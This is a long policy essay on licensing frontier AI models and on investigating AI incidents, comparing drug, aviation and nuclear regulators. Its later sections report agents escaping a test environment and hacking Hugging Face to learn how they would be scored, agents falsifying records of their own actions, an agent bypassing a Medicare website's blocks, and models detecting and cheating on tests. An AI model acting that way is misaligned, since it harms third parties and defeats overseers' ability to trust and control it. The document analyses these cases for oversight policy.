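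1. The developer applies, describes the model and its intended users, and pays a fee.
2. It submits evidence, including the results of tests that the agency chose in advance and an argument that the safeguards are strong enough.
3. The agency's staff repeat some of the tests, try to break the safeguards and question the engineers.
4. The agency approves the release, refuses it or asks for more evidence. It gives written reasons, which the developer can challenge.
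5. If the agency approves, it can attach conditions. The developer might have to limit the strongest hacking functions to vetted customers for three months and report any misuse.
6. If users later find a way around the safeguards, the agency can tighten the conditions or withdraw its approval.

The law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In other countries thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. Congress changed the law in 1962 to require explicit approval for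 new drugs. If silence counted as approval for AI models, an understaffed agency would approve some of them before it had finished reviewing them.

### Four kinds of licence

A government could require permission at several points, and the evidence available differs at each.

| What needs a licence | What the agency can judge | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its security, staff and safety record | A bad decision about one model |
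| A training run | The plan, the security of the weights and tests of earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| Internal use | Tests of the new model and the company's monitoring | Theft of the weights during training |
| A release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | Harm inside the company before the release |

A training run is the hardest of these to judge because the model doesn't exist yet. The agency could approve a run in stages, letting the developer use a tenth of the planned computing power, test the partly trained model and then ask to continue. A release is easier to judge, but by then the developer's staff may have been using the model for months. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug sitting on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas a thief could copy and run an unreleased model. They ask whether approval should start earlier, with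 large training runs or even the data centres where those runs take place.

An agency that issued all four licences for every model would soon fall behind, because developers change their models often. It could instead license each company once, review models likely to be significantly more capable than any it has seen, and require only a notice for minor updates.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

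In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked for something like the FDA. In their July white paper, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, as governments do in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing.

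*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, goes much further. It would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board, for 20 years. For less powerful AI, a national regulator would license large data centres, the training of advanced models and new applications of those models. Licensing data centres would give the regulator a second source of information, because their operators would notice a large training run that a developer had not declared.

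The law professor Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, is less sure about licences. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) proposes a five-member commission that could investigate companies, write rules, demand regular reports and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, and would report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. Sunstein writes "This is not clear" about both whether the commission should issue licences and whether AI companies should fund it. Without the power to issue licences, the commission would resemble Europe's AI Office with faster emergency powers.

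Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, but doubts that Congress can still arrange this after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He suggests that a president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. No court could enforce the promise, so the protection would be weakest under a president who wanted to interfere.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei compared AI models with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before anyone uses them, and wanted an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. His November essay applies the idea to earlier decisions as well. It proposes five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

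1. Developers must assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license must test the models and audit the companies. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer must admit embedded evaluators, who may work for the government or for a licensed private organisation.
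4. A developer must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The agency can lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets safety and security requirements for each level of ability, and can block models that reach the level without meeting them.

The second and fifth principles both let officials stop a model, but the fifth does not require them to show that a disaster is likely. Suppose the agency requires any developer training a model that can design viruses to have security that could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A developer with weaker security could not train such a model, even if its plans were harmless. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on the conservative opinion blog Hot Air, Amodei prefers such rules to a limit on computing power and suggests CAISSI as the agency. CAISSI would need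 a far larger budget to do this.

Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting the government to have "the ability to block" models through a defined process that avoids secret, arbitrary decisions. If the agency is slow, a power to block is weaker than an approval requirement, because a developer can presumably go ahead until the agency acts. Congress would have to choose between the two when writing the principles into law.

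The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. If a developer finished a much better model on 1 March and the wait was 90 days, its researchers would have to keep using older models to develop the next one until 30 May. They could probably use the new model for safety and security work. Deciding what counts as safety work would be difficult, since a tool that finds errors in training code can make a model both safer and more capable. A developer might also avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as "significant".

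Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts 14 days per model, while its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. That supports Amodei's case for a law, because each developer loses less ground to competitors when a rule binds them all. But according to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks even the longer wait is too short and that AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under Amodei's rules.

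### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

People who prefer a ban doubt that any agency could tell which models are safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a future model would pose. A very capable model might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If officials approved such a model by mistake, they might be unable to correct the mistake. Westover and Sheffield fear that developers would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

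This is a serious argument against approving superintelligence, but a ban requires much of the same work as licensing. Someone still has to define the prohibited ability, find the companies approaching it and test their models. If the tests are unreliable, a developer could build a model with that ability without anyone noticing. ControlAI's proposal addresses this by also prohibiting some precursors, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and by licensing work that comes close to what is banned.

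A ban also has to cover other countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and partly because he believes developers can make it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his disagreement with supporters of a ban is mainly about whether countries could verify such an agreement; otherwise, it is about the danger itself.

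### The case against any approval

Other critics think approval would do more harm than the models. A large company can pay lawyers and wait months for a decision, while a small one may run out of money, so an approval regime can protect established developers from competition. Hot Air accuses Amodei of wanting this, and quotes a critic who complains that a bill Anthropic circulated would have covered models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. The quoted critic estimates that today's largest models use about 10²⁷, which is 100 times as many. Doubts about Amodei's motives do not show that his proposal is wrong, but the objection to the threshold is a good one. Congress could address it by covering only the largest training runs, as California and New York do.

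American approval would not bind Chinese developers working in China, and Hot Air points out that they published new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A three-month delay would use up a quarter to half of that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by restricting chip exports, access to data centres and the copying of American models. These restrictions would make approval less risky for the United States but would not make foreign models safer.

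Libertarian writers would rely on lawsuits, intellectual property law and self-regulation instead of government approval. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval can exist alongside liability, as it does in medicine. An agency can also prevent injuries, whereas a court steps in after they happen.

### When a delay is worth its cost

An approval regime postpones good models as well as dangerous ones. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the benefits it postpones:

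*p × r × H > B × t*

Here *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster if the developer released it now, *r* is the share of that risk the review would remove, and *H* is the harm the disaster would do. *B* is the new model's monthly benefit over existing ones, and *t* is the delay in months.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a new model would bring $2 billion in benefits each month. A three-month review would then cost $6 billion. If the review halves a 2% chance of disaster, it is worth doing because it prevents an expected $10 billion of harm, but if the chance is only 0.2%, it is not worth doing because it prevents an expected $1 billion.

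The best length for a review also depends on how much danger each extra month removes. If the first month removes 30% of the danger, the second 15% and the third 5%, then at a 2% risk they prevent $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion of expected harm. The third month costs more than the $1 billion it saves, so the agency should stop after two.

If a foreign model would cause half of the harm anyway, the three-month review would prevent only $5 billion of harm, which is less than the review costs. Approval therefore becomes more valuable as it covers more of the world's developers.

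The arithmetic is easy, but nobody knows *p*. Carpenter and Ezell cite the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. They add that AI may also pose dangers nobody has thought of. If *H* includes human extinction, even a tiny *p* could justify an endless review. Carpenter and Ezell warn against automatically choosing the strictest rule because somebody can imagine a horrific outcome. An agency can at least publish its estimates and compare them with what happens, so that its reviews of later models use better estimates.

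### Where drug approval fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell looked at the conditions that make drug approval workable and asked whether frontier AI meets them. Several are missing or weaker:

- A drug is a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval. Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when it becomes a new product.
- Researchers know many of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as by damaging the liver, and can measure how often each occurs. They have no comparable list or statistics for AI.
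- The FDA knows about drug trials because companies must register a drug before testing it in people, and hospitals and outside scientists take part. An AI developer can run tests alone and keep quiet about bad results.
- Doctors, pharmacists and insurers help to control who gets a drug. Nobody has a similar role for a model whose weights are public.

The structure of the AI industry suits an approval system better. An agency could keep track of the few companies that train frontier models, and the operators of large data centres could report training runs. Drug companies have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the FDA because they earn the most from new products, which need its approval. Frontier developers depend on new models at least as much as drug companies depend on new drugs.

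Writing in 2024, Carpenter and Ezell did not regard any of these problems as permanent. Developers now file safety frameworks in Europe and California, and government institutes have tested dozens of models. Progress on testing has been less encouraging because models have learned to detect tests and cheat in them. An agency could handle changes to a model by tying each approval to a particular version, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit certificates.

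The FDA also has trouble getting companies to meet the conditions of approval. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later. A company has less reason to finish a study once it is selling the drug. An AI agency could address this by issuing approvals that expire unless the developer supplies the missing evidence.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

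The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also approve products before use. All three regulators have been too lenient in some cases and too strict in others.

| | FDA, for drugs | FAA, for aircraft | NRC, for reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence demanded | Laboratory and animal tests, then trials in people | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flights | Design, site and accident studies |
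| Time | Years of trials, then usually 8 to 12 months of review | Often five to nine years for a new type | Almost four years to license the newest large reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia |
| Who pays for the review | Drug companies pay about two-thirds | Mostly taxpayers and air passengers | Almost entirely the nuclear industry |
| An error of leniency | Approving the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks | Approving the Boeing 737 MAX | Licensing Three Mile Island's second reactor a year before it partly melted |
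| A possible error of strictness | Slow approvals in the 1960s and early 1970s, when many drugs reached Britain years earlier | Costly rules that kept some stall-warning devices out of small planes until 2014 | Expensive licensing that may have favoured coal |

The NRC's record shows why the harm from overly strict regulation is hard to see. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that fine particles from American coal plants caused about 460,000 deaths between 1999 and 2020. More nuclear plants would have prevented some of these deaths, but nobody can say how many, since cheap gas and construction problems also discouraged companies from building them. People who died from coal smoke never knew that a reactor might have saved them, whereas victims of a reactor accident would know whom to blame. Regulators therefore tend to worry more about approving something dangerous than about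 refusing something useful.

With AI, the pressure could easily go the other way. The public won't hear about a disaster the agency prevented, but a developer that loses billions of dollars because of a delay will complain loudly, and its customers may join in.

Deadlines make reviews faster but can make them worse. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were much more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The same could happen with AI, where the government has up to 30 days with a new model. An agency that could extend a review for a stated reason would have less need to make a risky decision at the deadline.

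Waiting five years for an aircraft to be approved is tolerable because airlines can safely keep flying their old ones. An AI agency that took as long would be reviewing obsolete models. The agency could save time by following training from the beginning, as the FDA follows drug trials, so that its staff already knew the model when the final application arrived.

### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

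An agency can also save time by letting the manufacturer check its own work, as the FAA does. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did these checks for the agency, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737 to create the MAX, and the new plane tended to raise its nose too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS made only small corrections and needed signals from two different kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing made it about four times as strong, extended it to low speeds and let a single sensor trigger it. Key FAA officials did not learn of these changes. The agency let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and approved the plane in March 2017.

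On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fault could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had, and did not let it fly again until November 2020.

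A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had supervised it badly. The FAA had delegated authority to some Boeing employees, who were supposed to act for the public even though Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of these employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress later made it illegal to interfere with their work and required the FAA to examine new safety-critical features more closely.

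AI developers also change their products late, for example by giving a model new tools after the main safety tests. Under an approval regime, any such change should reopen the assessment, and the people who check it should be able to contact the agency directly. Delegation is safest for routine work. The FAA could reasonably let Boeing approve a familiar type of seat, but MCAS was new and could crash the plane, so the agency needed to understand it for itself.

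### The June 2026 restrictions

The US government has already approved frontier models, although no law sets up an approval system. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump called for voluntary testing, the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers. The order to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign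 national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, probably because it could not check each user's nationality.

The government was worried about ways to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that these weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Anthropic was unlikely to win quickly in court, because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

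On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In return, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. These commitments resemble the conditions of a licence.

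Anthropic also added a filter to block the techniques that had worried the government. CyberScoop reports that, according to Anthropic, the filter stops them 99.9% of the time, but it also interferes with harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to judge how much switching off the models helped.

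In response to a government request, not an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this voluntary. According to The National (2026), the company did not want the arrangement to become permanent and expected a repeatable process for later models. Altman accepted that extensive safety tests were reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers". The wider release came 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

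The episode shows that the American government can stop a frontier model within a day and review it within weeks, far faster than any of the three older regulators. The Commerce Department had a power that CAISI and the California authorities lack. But it published neither its evidence nor its standard, and outsiders could not tell why it gave one company an order and another a request. Just Security notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect the government of singling the company out. An approval law with written criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials as well as developers.

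Export controls are also a poor tool for approval because they govern who gets a model. They could keep foreigners from using it but would not normally stop a developer from training a dangerous model in the United States or letting its American staff use it.

### Prospects in Congress

Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Passing a strong bill will still be difficult, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that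 Republicans would cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

Some Republicans support a form of approval. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deploying them. A company that deployed one anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This bill and the Sanders–Casar ban expire when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

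Anthropic's lobbying will affect the outcome too. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI doubts this promise, because the only federal bill the company has promoted would have let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests drafting the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to publicly support or oppose it.

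Supporters may have more success if they attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs. The annual defence bill is a plausible choice because Congress passes one every year and overrode his veto of it in January 2021, the only override of his first term. Mandatory testing and emergency powers could probably win more Republican votes than a full licensing agency, particularly if sponsors present them as protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Even if the rules passed, the agency enforcing them would need money from Congress every year, and an administration that disliked the law could leave its posts empty.

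## Reporting and investigating accidents

Even a strict approval agency will sometimes approve a dangerous model, and someone then has to find out why. Regulators are poorly suited to this because they look for violations they can punish, which gives the people who know most a reason not to talk. The Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide probe of AI developers, which an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026, has this problem, because the commission could use anything an engineer tells it in a case against her employer.

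In aviation, a separate body investigates accidents and has no power to fine anyone. It secures the evidence, determines the causes without assigning liability, publishes its findings and follows up on whether anyone has acted on them.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes control of the wreckage and the flight recorders. It can inspect records and subpoena witnesses. It usually invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to help, because they know the aircraft, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions alone. Nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear speaking frankly.

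An aircraft manufacturer takes part in a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation under the board's rules. In 2024, after a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, the NTSB cut off the company's access to information from the investigation.

The board can also criticise the regulator. On 29 January 2025 a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, reports that the NTSB blamed the FAA, which had let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes and had failed to act on recommendations to move them. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to find itself at fault.

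Getting people to act on recommendations is harder. The NTSB made 50 after the collision, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). One was for equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are, which the NTSB has urged since 2008. A Senate bill requiring the equipment fell one vote short in the House in February 2026. The House passed its own bill in April, but by late July the two chambers still hadn't agreed. The NTSB can only apply public pressure, which it did by publishing a comparison of its recommendations with an early version of the House bill.

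The National Transportation Safety Board's independence has weakened. President Trump dismissed one of its members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts are unlikely to protect the others from dismissal.

### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

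The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in 1976. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for instance, can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA's staff may call to ask for details. They then remove the pilot's name and add the account to a public database. If the FAA finds out about the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty, provided that the pilot reported the mistake within ten days and that it was unintentional and caused no accident.

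Records of near misses are useful only if someone studies them. In the three years before the Washington collision, helicopters and planes came dangerously close to each other near the same airport 85 times, according to FAA data.

AI developers already have many near misses to report. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically. A confidential reporting system would be harder to run in AI than in aviation, because with so few frontier developers, a description of an incident could identify the company. The system could still protect the employee who reported the incident.

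### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021 President Biden ordered the government to set up a board modelled on the NTSB to review major cyber incidents, as PubK's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in 2022. Its members were federal officials and private security experts who served part-time. Unlike the NTSB, it couldn't compel anyone to give evidence.

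The Cyber Safety Review Board's best report, from April 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had stolen US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated, but the board still concluded that the company could have prevented the theft and had an inadequate security culture. After repeated questions from the board, Microsoft corrected a public statement about the likely cause. This shows that a board without subpoena power can produce a critical report, at least when the company sells a lot of software to the government and would find it awkward to refuse to cooperate.

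In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating a Chinese cyberattack on American telephone companies. They never published a report on it. The administration didn't need Congress's consent because Congress had not created the board.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI admitted five days later that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

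OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with the security firm CrowdStrike among its advisers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company said it had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 4 July, for example, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

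OpenAI also invited METR to study the agents' behaviour, on terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). On 29 July, the two organisations agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then visited OpenAI three times. They published their report on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI published its own.

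They received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score their test.

They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which the company had deactivated. The agreement also excluded some of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's repairs would be enough.

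Some doubts remain even on the agreed questions. Some agents had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out that they had missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did much of their analysis. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have.

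Wijk and colleagues also admit that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because an airline can't decline an investigation.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Wreckage, records and witnesses | What companies volunteered | What OpenAI agreed to share |
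| What can it decide? | Causes and recommendations | Causes and recommendations | Answers to seven agreed questions |
| Who appoints and pays it? | The president, with the Senate's consent; taxpayers | Homeland Security officials; taxpayers | OpenAI chose METR; METR took no fee but used free computing |
| What follows if a company disobeys? | Courts enforce subpoenas, but recommendations don't bind | Nothing | Nothing |
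| Do staff and speed match? | About 400 staff; usually one to two years | Part-time members; five to eight months | Three people; four weeks |

METR and Redwood were much faster than the NTSB, which matters when a developer may release its next model within months. An AI investigator could combine the two approaches by publishing the basic facts within a month and studying the causes for longer.

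### The Medicare breach

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to review billions of earlier test and training runs, and it found another intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails to reconstruct much of what happened:

- **18 June** (19 June in Australia): An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gets around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reads non-public files.
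- **11 August:** OpenAI discovers the intrusion, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site.
- **11 September:** The agency's security staff see the email.
- **15 September:** They confirm the flaw, inform Australia's signals intelligence agency and take the site offline.
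- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public.

The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Ministers described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

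OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 30 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six incidents. The Medicare breach wasn't among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests it was left out because the framework puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track".

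The Australian government was slow as well. Its AI Safety Institute, which knows the most about such agents, heard nothing for nine days. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Both the company and the agency had reasons to control the publicity, so an investigator should be able to publish without either's consent.

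### Would any deadline have applied?

California, New York and the EU each set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, and a bill in Congress would add a federal deadline. In the table, each deadline runs from 11 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 14 August | No, it starts in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 August | Probably not |
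| Proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act | Seven days | 18 August | No, Congress hasn't passed it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 26 August | Probably not |

SB 53 covers incidents in which stolen or altered model weights, or a loss of control, cause death or injury, and those in which a catastrophic risk becomes real. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and it got around the website's blocks rather than its developer's controls. New York's law will cover much the same incidents, so it probably would have made no difference if it had taken effect earlier. The European rules apply to models on the EU market, but this was an internal model that entered an Australian site.

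The Hugging Face case is closer to California's definition, because some agents tried to falsify records that they expected a scorer to check. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and that this did not show a greater risk of catastrophe.

Shorter deadlines would not fix the main problems. The existing deadlines all start when the company discovers or confirms an incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. The reports also go to a regulator, not to the organisation the agent attacked. A better law would require developers to search their records regularly for such incidents and to warn the victim directly. Australia could still include both duties in its planned law.

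Under the federal bill, developers could file an initial report before they finish investigating and add to it later, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. This is a sensible way to address OpenAI's explanation for its delay. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a seven-day limit for the developer and a 48-hour limit for the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases.

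### A permanent investigator

Two bills in Congress would create a permanent investigative body. Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would have five members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would run an anonymised system for reporting near misses.

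Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board the act would create would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could not enforce rules and would not assign liability. The board would need a majority vote of its members to open each investigation. Because a statute would establish it, the board would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board.

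Both boards would focus on cyber incidents. Markey's board would cover federal systems and others that matter to the country, particularly critical infrastructure. Hugging Face might qualify, but an Australian government website probably wouldn't. Neither board would have clear authority over an accident that involved no hacking, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's safety research.

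An AI investigator would also need unusual kinds of evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Much of this is impossible if the company has deleted the model or its records. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to preserve forensic records after an incident.

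These bills too will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control the subpoena power, so committees could question developers themselves. But they would have few technical staff, and engineers are unlikely to admit mistakes in a televised hearing.

### Trade secrets and security flaws

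Developers can object that a full account of an accident would reveal how they train their models and show criminals which flaws to exploit. OpenAI withheld some information about how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack. It also limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100.

Aviation investigators have for decades had to explain crashes publicly while protecting confidential information. The NTSB sees manufacturers' confidential designs, but the law restricts what it can release. It also doesn't publish cockpit voice recordings, only the relevant parts of a transcript.

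In cybersecurity, researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once the maker has fixed it, or after about 90 days if it hasn't. This works less well for AI, because a developer may not know how to fix a flaw such as a model's tendency to cheat, and other companies' models may have the same flaw. Those companies also have the most to gain from a warning, so an investigator could give them the sensitive details in confidence and publish the general causes immediately.

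The NTSB decides for itself, within the limits of the law, which details are too sensitive to publish, whereas OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report, wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", and a law to require both after severe incidents if companies don't offer them.

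## International bodies and joint projects

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare website belonged to an American company, so an Australian investigator might have struggled to get its records. Models and the damage they do cross borders more easily than regulators can. International bodies could help countries agree on the science, set common rules, verify compliance, and build AI jointly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides this work among four possible institutions.

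| Institution | Main job | Existing models | Main difficulty |
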